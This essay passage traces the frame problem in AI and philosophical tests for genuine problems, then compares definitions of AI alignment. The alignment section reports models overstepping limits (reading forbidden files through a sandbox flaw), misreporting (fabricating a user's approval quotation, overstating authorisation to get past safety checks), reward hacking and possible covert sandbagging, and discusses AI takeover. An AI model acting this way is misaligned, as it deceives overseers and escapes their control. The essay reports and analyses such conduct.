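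Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in small pieces called tokens. A mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". Millière and Buckner describe the weights as reflecting contextual relevance, so the design of these models may seem to answer the relevance question already.

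But this explains only where some of the selection happens, as Baars's workspace theory did for the brain, and not why the right word is selected. In its basic form, attention also computes a weight for every pair of tokens, however unimportant, whereas Dennett thought a successful robot must leave irrelevant things unexamined. A text of 1,000 tokens has up to a million such pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has up to a hundred million. R2D1 ran out of time doing something similar. A transformer can finish in time because the calculations are simple and modern chips do enormous numbers of them at once.

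Training accounts for part of what attention leaves unexplained. It adjusts the network over trillions of words, strengthening whatever helps with prediction. Dreyfus hoped that experience shaped the brain's attractors in roughly this way, but researchers can examine and experiment on a language model far more easily than on a brain. Millière and Buckner describe some small examples. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased information about whether the subject was singular or plural from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at such agreement, so it had been using that information. Others trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other, and the models still got agreement right when many words came between them.

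Researchers have begun to explain how a language model picks out the word that matters and ignores a distracting one, but grammarians had already worked out which word matters. Nobody has a comparable rule for everyday relevance, such as when roadworks affect the taste of tea.

Behaviour alone can still count against Fodor, because a machine that fixed beliefs as people do would refute him even if nobody understood how it worked. His defenders can reply that language models do well only on problems close to their training examples, and Millière and Buckner report sceptics who think so. Experimenters can test this by giving models unfamiliar problems. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that neural networks could handle large amounts of structured information, and that doubt already looks mistaken.

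The success of networks gives less support to the view that the mind works by inference over stored sentences, because a network that works without such sentences doesn't show how they could capture relevance.

### The outcomes so far

| Version | Outcome | How the dispute ended | What current systems add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Solved for fixed lists of actions and fluents; a growing list still needs someone to revise the axioms | Sound argument, then consensus that several methods are adequate | Models can work from a short description of effects, without frame axioms |
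| Inference | Solved in logic for actions with definite effects; bypassed in neural networks | Consensus among engineers, with some proofs | Fast parallel calculation, but also copying errors |
| Relevance | Neither solved nor dissolved; bypassed in a growing range of tasks | Natural death in most of AI; still open in philosophy | Competent behaviour, and systems that researchers can take apart |

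The last row is the most likely to change. If researchers could trace how a model picks one useful fact from everything it has learned, and predict when it will miss one, they would have an answer to the relevance version for that kind of machine, though it might not be the answer for people. For now, the only way to find out where a model fails to identify what is relevant is to test it on unfamiliar cases.

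## How can one tell a real problem from a pseudo-problem or a reframing?

In 1985, a newcomer to the frame problem could have heard from McCarthy that logicians had essentially solved it, from Dennett that it was a deep discovery, and from Fodor that it showed how little anyone understood about thought. By then, philosophers had spent more than fifty years asking what makes a problem genuine. Their accounts lead to different conclusions about these claims, which we can compare with what happened.

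### Two geographers and a mountain

In *The Meaning Criterion* (1928), the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap imagines two geographers who go to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist, who believes that physical things exist in their own right, and the other is an idealist, who believes that only our perceptions are real. They will agree on whether the mountain is there, and on its height and shape. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is also real. Neither can describe an observation that would support one side against the other. Carnap concluded that both theses were meaningless rather than false, and a dispute of this kind is called a pseudo-problem.

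Carnap required only that a statement have factual content, which is a weaker condition than being testable. A statement is testable if we can say how to bring about an experience that would count for or against it. It has factual content if such an experience is merely conceivable. He gives the example of a certain red whose sight causes terror. Nobody knows how to find it, but we can describe what seeing it would be like.

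Fodor's claim that no known kind of computation could settle beliefs as people do was in a similar position. In 1985 nobody could build a machine to refute it, though people could describe one. The relevance version was therefore a real problem by Carnap's standard, and that judgment has held up, since later machines provided evidence that bears on Fodor's claim. The standard helps little with the representation version, because whether some formulas imply a conclusion is a matter of logic, not experience.

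Part of the quarrel does resemble the geographers'. Hayes and Dennett could have agreed about everything a program did and still disagreed about whether its failure was an instance of "the frame problem", and no experiment could have settled that. Dreyfus's similar-sounding complaint that Brooks's robots only finessed the problem can be tested, because it implies that the robots will fail when familiar cues change their meaning.

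According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap's influence declined when his school, logical empiricism, lost its dominance in the 1950s and 60s. Critics had objected, among other things, that the criterion seemed to fail its own standard. Few philosophers in 1985 would have used it to call a problem meaningless. It is still a good way to detect an argument about a word, but not a question that has plenty of factual content and rests on a false belief.

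### Jigsaws, houses and poor neighbourhoods

Kuhn (1962) argues in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that most scientific research is puzzle-solving. A puzzle, in his sense, is sure to have a solution, and rules limit what counts as one. Arranging jigsaw pieces into a pretty pattern doesn't solve the jigsaw, because the solver has to use every piece, picture side up, and fit them together without forcing. A jigsaw made of pieces from two boxes may have no solution. Kuhn thought that problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace were often not puzzles, because they too might have no solution.

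The representation version was a puzzle in this sense. Logic supplied the rules, and McCarthy was sure there was a solution and thought he had found it. The relevance version was not a puzzle, because nobody had rules for telling a solution from an impressive performance. Kuhn says specialists reject such problems as metaphysical, as another discipline's business, or as too much trouble to be worth the time. Most of AI treated Fodor's question in roughly this way, as Kuhn's account would have predicted, but the neglect wasn't evidence that the question was empty. Kuhn himself warned that a field's shared methods can cut it off from important problems that its tools don't fit.

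Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He described a well-structured problem as one with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the start, the goal and every state in between, and knows what each move does. If the problem involves acting in the outside world, that knowledge has to match the laws of nature exactly. All of this has to take a practicable amount of computation.

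Even chess is not a fully well-structured problem. It has a best move in principle, but the programs of the time couldn't search far enough to find it, so they relied on a rough estimate of how good a position was. The opponent's replies then kept changing the problem. Simon said it was only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

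Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the start, nothing determines what would count as the right house, and the possible materials range from marble to ice. The architect works on one part at a time. Thinking about the heating reminds the architect that the rooms should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and that it may be five below zero outside, and for a while the problem is well structured. Simon thought a machine could work like this if it had two components. One would solve the small, well-defined task of the moment, and the other would recognise when something in memory had become relevant and add it to the task. A robot could use what it sensed in the same way, correcting its picture of the world as it went.

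Simon concluded that AI would need no new kind of concept to handle ill-structured problems. On this view, the relevance version of the frame problem, as it stood in 1985, mostly required building a large memory and indexing it well. He was right that ill structure is no barrier in principle, since machines now write long programs from loosely worded requests. But his second component, which he drew as a box in a diagram, had to do exactly what Fodor thought nobody could explain. Simon expected designers to store knowledge in a simple, uniform format and retrieve it by recognising familiar features. The machines that came closest to doing this learned from enormous amounts of text instead, and they store what they learned in a format that no designer chose.

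In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, published "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They contrasted the "tame" problems of mathematics and engineering with the "wicked" problems of social policy, such as poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe poverty depends on what they think would relieve it. Planners can't clearly tell when they have finished. They also can't undo a failed attempt, and the people affected judge the result by different values.

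The frame problem isn't wicked in most of these ways. A designer whose robot fails to think of the bomb can try again with another robot, and everyone agrees about what the robot should have done. The lack of a stopping point does fit, but it is the thinker, like Hamlet, who doesn't know when to stop. By Rittel and Webber's standard, all three versions were probably tame. That label was correct for the representation version but made the relevance version look easier than it was, since the relevance version stayed unsolved even though no values were in conflict. Their account is more useful as a reply to people who think a problem without an agreed formulation can't be real, because poverty has no agreed formulation and hardly anyone would deny that it is a real problem.

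### What would have to give way

The philosopher Larry Laudan instead divided the problems science aims to solve into two basic types, empirical and conceptual, according to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a commentary on his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. An empirical problem is about the world, while a conceptual problem is a defect in a theory, such as inconsistency or vagueness. The representation version was closer to a conceptual problem, because logic-based AI had no brief way to state something it needed to. The relevance version was an empirical problem about how people do something they evidently do.

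Laudan thought that an unsolved empirical problem counts against a theory only once a rival theory has solved it. In 1985 no theory of the mind explained how people find what is relevant. Fodor was therefore justified in calling the problem unsolved, but not in counting it against computational theories in particular, and that judgement has held up well.

Replying to critics in *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) said that a theory solves a problem if the theory and the starting conditions together imply a description of the state of affairs that poses the problem. Reiter's axioms meet this standard, since they imply that the painted object is blue and in the garden. A language model doesn't meet it for the relevance version of the frame problem, even when it gives a visitor sensible directions to a library, because nobody can derive from a theory of the model which facts it will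 pick out.

Laudan also argued that it is irrational to adopt a goal if we don't know how to achieve it, couldn't recognise it on reaching it, and couldn't tell whether we were getting closer. He was attacking the idea that science aims at truth, but the same objection can be raised against research problems. He admitted that he still needed clear criteria for telling one problem from another, as did the people arguing about the frame problem.

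Thomas Nickles came closest to supplying criteria for telling real problems from pseudo-problems. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asked how far the constraints on a problem's solution determine what the problem is, using the physics of heat radiation between 1859 and 1900 as a test case. His 1981 account, as described in Dardashti's *A Philosophical Perspective on Problems in Physics* (2021), defines a problem as a demand for some goal together with a set of constraints. On this account, two scientists can share the goal but disagree about the constraints.

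Dardashti applies this to the mass of the Higgs particle, which is about 125 GeV. In the standard calculation, this small number is the difference between two enormous ones. Many physicists assume that nature contains no such "unlikely conspiracy" and that no unknown particles affect the calculation. Some have dropped the second assumption and looked for new particles. Others question the first, and without it there may be little left to explain. So judging whether a problem is real often requires judging how good the reasons are for each constraint.

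For the frame problem, the goal was a program that reaches the right conclusions about what holds after an action. People wanted to meet it under at least four constraints:

1. The program's knowledge consists of sentences in logic.
2. The logic is monotonic, so new premises never cancel old conclusions.
3. The designer doesn't have to write an axiom for each thing that an action leaves alone.
4. The designer doesn't have to list every way in which a fact can change.

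Brooks gave up the first, McCarthy's circumscription the second, the frame axioms of 1969 the third, and Reiter's successor state axioms the fourth. An analyst who wrote out such a list in 1985 would have seen that McCarthy and Fodor were working on different problems, since Fodor wanted to know how people think and cared very little how many axioms a designer had to write. Writing out such a list is the best advice the analyst could have taken from any of the philosophers' accounts.

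But this account is too strict. Strictly speaking, as Dardashti notes, any change in the constraints is a change in the problem. By that standard Reiter didn't solve the problem of 1969 either, because McCarthy and Hayes never said that the list of actions was closed. Some changes of constraint matter more than others, and the account gives us no way to identify them.

### Five tests

The history of the frame problem offers more practical guidance, in the form of five tests.

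A problem passes the *success test* if one can say what would count as solving it without naming a method. The story of the gun that unloaded itself shows why the definition of success should not include the method. If the aim was to formalise non-monotonic reasoning, McCarthy had achieved it by 1985. But Hanks and McDermott asked whether a program would conclude that the man in the story was dead, and McCarthy's method, circumscription, failed by that standard.

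Brooks's robots illustrate the *independence test*, which is to check whether a difficulty arises under rival theories and designs or only under one. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, had no stored description to update, but Toto stored a map, and the difficulty of updating returned. Any machine that must keep track of things out of sight therefore faces it. A difficulty that arises under only one design can still be real for the people who use that design, as the representation version of the frame problem was.

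The *failure test* is whether recognisable failures occur and whether we can see their number rise or fall. For decades the best-known failures to judge relevance were those of Dennett's three imaginary robots. Nobody could say whether machines were better at judging relevance in 1995 than in 1985, and most of the field lost interest. Logicians, meanwhile, could measure their progress by counting axioms, and programmers could measure theirs by timing their programs. Failures also have to be counted over the same range of tasks throughout. Programs in micro-worlds had few failures of relevance partly because researchers had removed most of the things that could matter.

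The *replacement test*, modeled on STRIPS, is whether the thing that replaces a dropped question serves the purpose for which people asked it. The lists of changes in STRIPS served that purpose wherever the designer could complete them, but they did not work for Dennett's first robot.

*The Old Problem Problem* discusses a general form of this worry. P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that anyone who replaces a troublesome concept with a better one has changed the subject, not solved the old problem. The objection still lacks a fully satisfactory answer. For a practical problem, though, changing the subject is harmless if the task still gets done.

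The *identity test* is whether the problem that was solved or dissolved is the one that was in dispute, or only something with the same name. McCarthy wrote that the frame problem was essentially solved just after explaining that he meant the narrow one. Someone who knew the term from Dennett and read only that verdict would have thought that the robot outside the door could now ignore what didn't matter. Kuhn describes how eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. In Kuhn's view, this would have defined a new puzzle without solving the old one. In 1750 someone worked out how to derive the observed motion from the original law.

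A quick way to apply the identity test is to ask what each party would have accepted as a solution. Reiter's axioms would have largely satisfied McCarthy but would have done nothing to solve Fodor's problem.

| Test | Representation version | Inference version | Relevance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes: a short set of formulas with the right consequences | Yes: the work doesn't grow with the number of unchanged facts | For particular tasks only; there is no agreed general standard |
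| Independence | Arises only for designers who state the effects of actions in logic | Arises for any system that stores a description of the world and updates it | Has come back in every design given a wide enough range of tasks |
| Failure | Wrong or missing conclusions, which anyone can check | Slow programs, and errors in copying facts forward | Imaginary cases in 1985; test scores now, on short lists of facts |
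| Replacement | STRIPS does the job where the designer can list every change | Leaving untouched facts alone does the job in the same settings | Fixed cues do the job in narrow tasks; trained networks do it in many more, with failures that are hard to predict |
| Identity | Reiter answered the original question for fixed lists | Thielscher answered it for actions with definite effects | Answers to the other two versions don't touch it |

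The version of the frame problem with the clearest standard of success also depends most on a single design. McCarthy and Hayes could say exactly what they wanted because they had already decided that the machine would reason in logic. Since their question depended on that decision, much of the field could later avoid the question by using machines of a different design.

### A circle, an embryo and a beam of light

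Tests drawn from one problem will naturally fit that problem, so it is worth trying them on some others.

Greek geometers wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, these instruments can produce only lengths obtained by a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and square roots. Every such number is a root of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a root of any such polynomial. It follows that √π isn't either, so the construction is impossible.

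The problem was always clear, although it fails Hadamard's requirement that a solution exist. The straightedge and compass are one of Nickles's constraints, even though they look like a method, because a geometer who accepts them still has to find the construction. The success test should therefore exclude only problem statements that give away the answer, and on that reading this problem passes.

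The difficulty of squaring the circle also disappears under a different design. Archimedes could do it with a spiral, but nobody concludes that the straightedge-and-compass problem was unreal. The failure test can mislead here. As an approximation of π, 22/7 is off by about 0.0013 and 355/113 by less than 0.0000003, and both fractions are easy to construct. Someone who tracked the error would have seen it shrink by a factor of more than four thousand and would have expected an exact construction fairly soon. The smaller error was useful to surveyors, but it did not mean that the problem had a solution.

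The idea of a vital force was less precise. Many biologists once held that living things need a force or principle beyond physics and chemistry. "What is the vital force?" fails the success test because it specifies the kind of answer in advance. But it arose from good questions. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva instead of half of one. He thought no machine could do this, and concluded that something non-physical was directing the embryo. The observation itself meets the independence test, since every theory of development has to account for it.

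Biologists answered such questions one at a time. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar even though the juice contained no living cells. Later work explained heredity by genes and much of development by chemical signals between cells. No experiment proved that there was no vital force, but eventually biologists no longer needed the idea. The replacement test settles this case because the new explanations accounted for what the force had been meant to explain.

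The relevance version could disappear in the same way, if researchers explained how people and machines select what matters in one kind of situation after another until nobody could say what general question remained. They would have to explain the selections, as Buchner's successors explained fermentation. Building a machine that selects well would not be enough, since people can brew good beer without knowing how fermentation works.

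The ether is the hardest case for the tests. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light between two paths at right angles and slowly turned the apparatus. If the Earth was moving through the ether, the interference fringes formed where the beams met again should have shifted by about four tenths of a fringe's width. The shift they measured was at most a twentieth of that.

A physicist who applied the tests that year would have found little wrong with the question. Success was easy to define, since the answer would be a speed in some direction. The failures were exact and repeatable. The independence test needs a rival theory, but nearly every physicist who thought light was a wave also thought it needed a medium. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald suggested that moving bodies shrink slightly in the direction of travel, which would hide the effect. Kuhn writes that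 Einstein saw evidence against the existing theories in what Lorentz and FitzGerald had treated as puzzles within them.

The tests can't expose a false assumption that everybody shares until somebody thinks of an alternative. They are more useful afterwards, for judging a claim that a problem has dissolved. Einstein could show that his theory explained what the old one had explained, but Dreyfus, who made a similar claim about the frame problem, could not show this for his own account.

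### What could anyone have known in 1985?

Three extra cases don't show that the tests are reliable. All three are famous and finished, so they leave out problems that people forgot. Passing four tests out of five doesn't mean a problem has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, and adding up passes would be a mistake anyway, because the tests measure different things. The independence test measures how far a difficulty reaches, while the identity test applies more to claims about a problem than to the problem itself.

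One case can still refute a general rule, and the frame problem refutes two. The first is that solving the precise version of a problem also settles the vaguer version. The second is that a difficulty that disappears under a new design is gone for good, since one such difficulty returned with Toto's map. Arguments that a newer problem is confused, or nearly solved, often depend on a rule like these, and it is fair to ask why the rule should hold for that problem.

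The objection from hindsight is more troublesome. We already know which story about a gun circumscription failed on and which robot needed a map, so we can easily write tests that pick out the right episodes. The strength of the objection depends on how many of the tests people could have used before the results were known.

The success and identity tests require only careful reading, and McCarthy used a version of both when he asked Haugeland for simple test cases and proposed separate names for the narrow and general problems. The failure test was already available for the representation version, because the gun story needs only four axioms and can be worked through by hand. But when McCarthy declared the narrow problem essentially solved, a year before Hanks and McDermott published that story, nobody had yet thought of the right example.

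For the relevance version, researchers could not apply the failure test until machines had a wide enough range of tasks to fail in informative ways. In 1985 they mostly could not test for independence either, because Brooks was only starting to build his robots and neural networks were only coming back into fashion. Nobody knew whether the difficulty was peculiar to stored sentences. Researchers could run the replacement test on STRIPS, which was fourteen years old, but not on robots that had yet to be built.

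In an ongoing dispute, it therefore makes sense to begin with the tests of success and identity, which can be applied without building new machines. Someone who had used only those two tests in 1985 would not have known whether Fodor was right about the mind, but would have known that if McCarthy succeeded, as he later did, his success would not answer Fodor.

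## Which definitions of alignment say what success would be?

In September 2026 OpenAI launched a model that its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". To check whether it is the most aligned, we need to know what "aligned" means, and at least five definitions are in use. We can apply the success test to each definition, and the identity test to any announcement that someone has solved alignment.

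### The assistant who bought apples

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Many alignment researchers use this definition, which they call intent alignment. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned by Christiano's definition, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Knowing more about the operator would make it more useful but not more aligned.

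The definition separates a system's motives from its competence. A well-meaning system will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely than a hostile one to cause a catastrophe. Another researcher, Wei Dai, objected that this division moves some urgent problems out of alignment and into competence. A well-meaning system could still give people wrong but very persuasive moral arguments and damage the values it was trying to serve. Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't settle which problems matter most.

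It is easy to say what success would be for a human assistant, but harder for a machine. Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise, partly because nobody knows how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. Knowing what a system's training rewarded isn't enough to tell us what it is trying to do. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, yet most people spend their days trying to do other things. The phrase "what the operator wants" is also unclear, and Christiano counted clarifying it as part of the problem.

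Even when the concepts are clear, behaviour may not reveal the motive. A sincere assistant and one that is biding its time may do the same work while someone is watching. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Mark's network and Ted's job applicants

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) brought the question into economics and distinguished direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

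In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes users much more politically polarised, and Mark leaves it running. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

In another example, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the data. The program infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and repeats the bias in the earlier decisions it learned from. This is a failure of direct alignment, and Ted could discover it by checking whom the program recommends. When operators can state their goals, they can often observe whether a system has met them.

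However, Korinek and Balwit's definition requires the system in one place to *pursue* the operator's goals and in another to *accomplish* them. The assistant with the apples pursues the goals but doesn't accomplish them. Korinek and Balwit say that a person delegating a task ultimately cares about what the agent does, and they count mistakes in conveying the goal as a source of misalignment. By that standard, the apple case is a failure of direct alignment but is consistent with intent alignment.

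Social alignment is harder to verify. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal version, based on the formulas economists use to combine everyone's welfare into one ranking of outcomes, but say it is unattainable in practice. That leaves a partial ranking, in which society prefers some outcomes to others and doesn't rank the rest. People can use it to recognise some clear failures, perhaps including Mark's network, but they can't use it to certify that a system has done the best for everyone.

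### Human values and a benevolent coup

The most ambitious common definition, used in many introductions to the subject, is that an AI system is aligned if it pursues human values. A system could be aligned in this sense even if it refused its operator's order to run a fraud. But nobody could tell whether a system had succeeded until someone specified whose values count when people disagree.

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024) describes a narrower version, which a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, consolidated in the late 2010s. In this version, an advanced AI agent either has learned a human utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people value them) or is motivated to take over. Solving alignment means getting the agent to learn the function. Like "What is the vital force?", this fails the success test because it specifies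 the kind of answer in advance. Grietzer points out that people treat their friends well without a full account of what the friends care about, so learning such a function may not be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because a system can understand human values without caring about them.

If an AI system seized power and then governed extremely well, it might be aligned with human values, unless governing ourselves is one of those values. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI would consider the takeover a clear failure.

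In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes a definition of success for that worry: building superintelligent agents that don't seek power in unintended ways, and being able to get the main benefits of such agents. This does not require full alignment with human values or permanent control. An agent that helped its owner swindle pensioners but never sought power for itself would meet the condition on power-seeking without being socially aligned.

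A takeover would plainly show that alignment had failed, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of success, because the system may simply have lacked the ability or the opportunity. Anthropic faced this difficulty in an August 2026 Risk Report, which assessed its own models and listed eight routes to catastrophe, including planting backdoors in code and copying a model to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to that part of the report, identifies one claim as central: that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. In many of the other arguments, Anthropic reasons that a certain kind of misalignment is probably absent because it has not observed any and the models probably could not have hidden it. Those arguments lose most of their force if the central claim is false.

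### A definition with no finish line

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) is the newest of the five accounts. It builds on the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise when the objective given to an AI system differs from the principal's true objective, or when the principal and the system have unequal information.

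Predictive policing is an example of a wrong objective. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the models learn from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as well as where crimes took place. Officers go to neighbourhoods with many past arrests and make more arrests there, and the next model's predictions lead the police to send still more officers.

Unequal information can cause trouble even when the objective is right. A principal may not know what the agent is like before delegating, may be unable to see what it does, or may be unable to prove afterwards that it did the job badly. These problems include cases that intent alignment leaves out, such as the well-meant apples.

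The information condition would be too strict as a complete definition, though. Korinek and Balwit note that people often delegate a task because the agent knows more than they do. A system that knew only what its operator knew would satisfy the condition but be of little use. LaCroix claims only that problems *can* arise from unequal information, so the account is more useful for locating misalignment than for determining when it has been eliminated.

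LaCroix doesn't think this is a defect. LaCroix calls talk of "solving" alignment a "category mistake", because alignment is a class of problems that occur to a greater or lesser degree. The useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". People can observe parts of the answer, for instance by comparing a system's formal objective with its stated purpose. LaCroix says AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, comes close to full alignment because its target is narrow and few people have conflicting stakes in it. On Christiano's definition, it is hard to call AlphaFold aligned at all, since it has no representation of an operator.

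### Complaints about the word

Grietzer wrote for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation that studies AI together with markets, governments and other institutions. Its complaint is that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems:

1. preventing AI agents from taking over;
2. making the way AI systems process information intelligible to people;
3. making AI systems good at solving problems as specified;
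4. making sure that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it;
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function;
6. making sure that AI has good effects on society in the long term.

Anyone who treats one of these problems as central is assuming a good deal about how it relates to the others. For example, many mainstream AI researchers count work on the third problem as alignment, while people who worry about the first may dismiss the same work as ordinary product improvement. Grietzer thinks both sides should say how they expect progress on one problem to affect the other, and that they can avoid doing so because they both use the word "alignment".

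One reader replied that broad labels are useful. Nobody proposes to abolish the word "ethics", although it covers everything from rules for allocating donated organs to the question of whether moral claims can be true. This is a fair defence of "alignment" as the name of a field. But companies also announce that a model is aligned, and nobody makes a comparable claim to have solved ethics.

In January 2025 the researcher John Wentworth gave another reason why the problem is hard to state. A farmer who wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order has a clear goal only if the hens have a pecking order. If the first hen pecks the second, the second pecks the third and the third pecks the first, no hen is third. Similarly, aligning an AI system with a person's values makes sense only if the person has values distinct from what they say and choose, and the system behaves as though it had a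 goal. Wentworth thinks both conditions roughly hold, but he treats them as empirical claims that could be false. He adds that farmers understood pecking orders for centuries before anyone studied them, so a lack of good measurements is no reason to drop the question.

His argument also implies that a language model by itself is neither aligned nor misaligned. It can be one or the other only once someone gives it a task and connects it to tools or users, and the same model may be aligned in one product but not in another.

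Another complaint is that the usual definition is broader than the goal of most of the research. Introductions to the subject refer to human values, but most alignment work on leading models trains them to help users with their tasks and tries to ensure that they don't aim at a catastrophe. The reason is partly practical. A company can pay people to compare two poems and train a model on their preferences, but it can't collect examples of a just society in the same way. If researchers said they had solved alignment, a reader might expect a good future for everyone, when the researchers meant only that they had built a helpful and harmless assistant.

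### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have to decide which models to release before there is an agreed definition of alignment. They publish test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports tests for "misalignment-related behaviors", including lying, excusing harmful actions, attempting to escape from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a trick instead of doing the task. Overall, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

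This compares models with one another and doesn't establish how little misbehaviour would make a model aligned. The tests do detect recognisable failures, though. In one case during Anthropic's own use, Fable 5.1 needed a person's explicit approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation the person had never written. The model got round safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in less than 0.01% of the activity Anthropic monitored.

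But a list of behaviours does not settle every case. During testing by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Escaping a sandbox is on Anthropic's list, yet the company did not consider the incident evidence of "significant misalignment". Anthropic noted that the model had not hidden what it was doing, had changed nothing outside the test and did not seem to be looking for weaknesses. Some of these reasons concern what the model was trying to do, so Anthropic returned to something like Christiano's definition to interpret the behaviour.

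Anthropic had adopted a different kind of definition in its August Risk Report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model, and the computation "need not be observable". A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the written principles on which Anthropic trains its models. Mowshowitz likes the definition but objects that breaking a law or a company's principles is sometimes justified. He thinks the reasonable person should also have to find the computation unacceptable on reflection.

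This definition describes success without naming a method, since a model would be aligned in a given situation if none of its computations were of this kind. Checking whether a model meets it is difficult because the reasonable person may need tools for reading a model's computations that nobody has built. Anthropic's two usages fit together if the behaviours on the list are evidence of the hidden property. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, and the company says in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

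OpenAI's usage also combines the two. In Astra's system card, OpenAI calls a model's alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an extra layer, so alignment has to be something in the model itself. But the evidence for it comes from behaviour. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model only pretending to be aligned could still pass many of the published tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, which is close to a pass mark. A model that passes has met OpenAI's standard for internal use, which is a much smaller achievement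 than solving any of Grietzer's six problems.

### Which definitions pass

| Definition | Can one say what success would be? | What a claim of success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Yes for a human assistant; for a machine, only with an account of "trying" | Whether the system is competent, and whether its operator means well |
| Direct alignment | Yes, where the operator can state the goal | What happens to everyone else |
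| Social alignment | Only by comparing outcomes that society can rank | How to choose among the outcomes it can't rank |
| Human values at large | Not until someone says whose values count | What the system would do when people disagree |
| Principal-agent account | No, and LaCroix doesn't think one should try | How much alignment is enough, and who decides |
| No takeover | Yes, but only failure can show itself conclusively | What people use the system for |

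Success is clearest under two definitions of alignment, direct alignment on a clearly stated task and the absence of a takeover. Neither is what most people would understand by "aligned with human values". Success would be as clear under intent alignment if researchers could say what it means for a machine to try to do something.

"Alignment" has been used for different problems, much as "the frame problem" was when McCarthy used it for a question about logic and Dennett used it for a question about thinking. In both cases, people also disputed who had used the term first. Wei Dai argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used "alignment" broadly before Christiano narrowed it, and Christiano cited an early statement of theirs that was close to his own definition. Christiano cared more that each problem had a name than which problem was called "alignment",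 and McCarthy was similarly willing to give the broad frame problem a new name.

McCarthy's frame problem was narrow, and a logician could check a solution on paper against an exact standard. No general definition of alignment has such a standard, so a claim to have solved alignment is even easier to misread than McCarthy's claim about the frame problem.

The misreading could also do more harm with alignment. Reiter's axioms didn't help Dennett's robots, but they didn't make the robots worse. Progress on one definition of alignment can be a setback on another. If Mark's engineers improve the direct alignment of his recommendation system, it will become better at keeping people on the network, and probably at polarising them too.

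## Can human values be recovered from human behaviour?

Researchers have made one version of alignment precise enough to test against Hadamard's conditions. In this version, called inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works out what a person values by watching what the person does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three early ways of doing this.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each step is. The machine then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward one step from now counts nine tenths as much as an immediate one. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. If it worked well enough, a developer could give a machine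 the recovered reward function, and nobody would have to write down human values.

A trivial reward function always fits the observed behaviour. If every step has a reward of zero, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

### Two reasons to walk through the park

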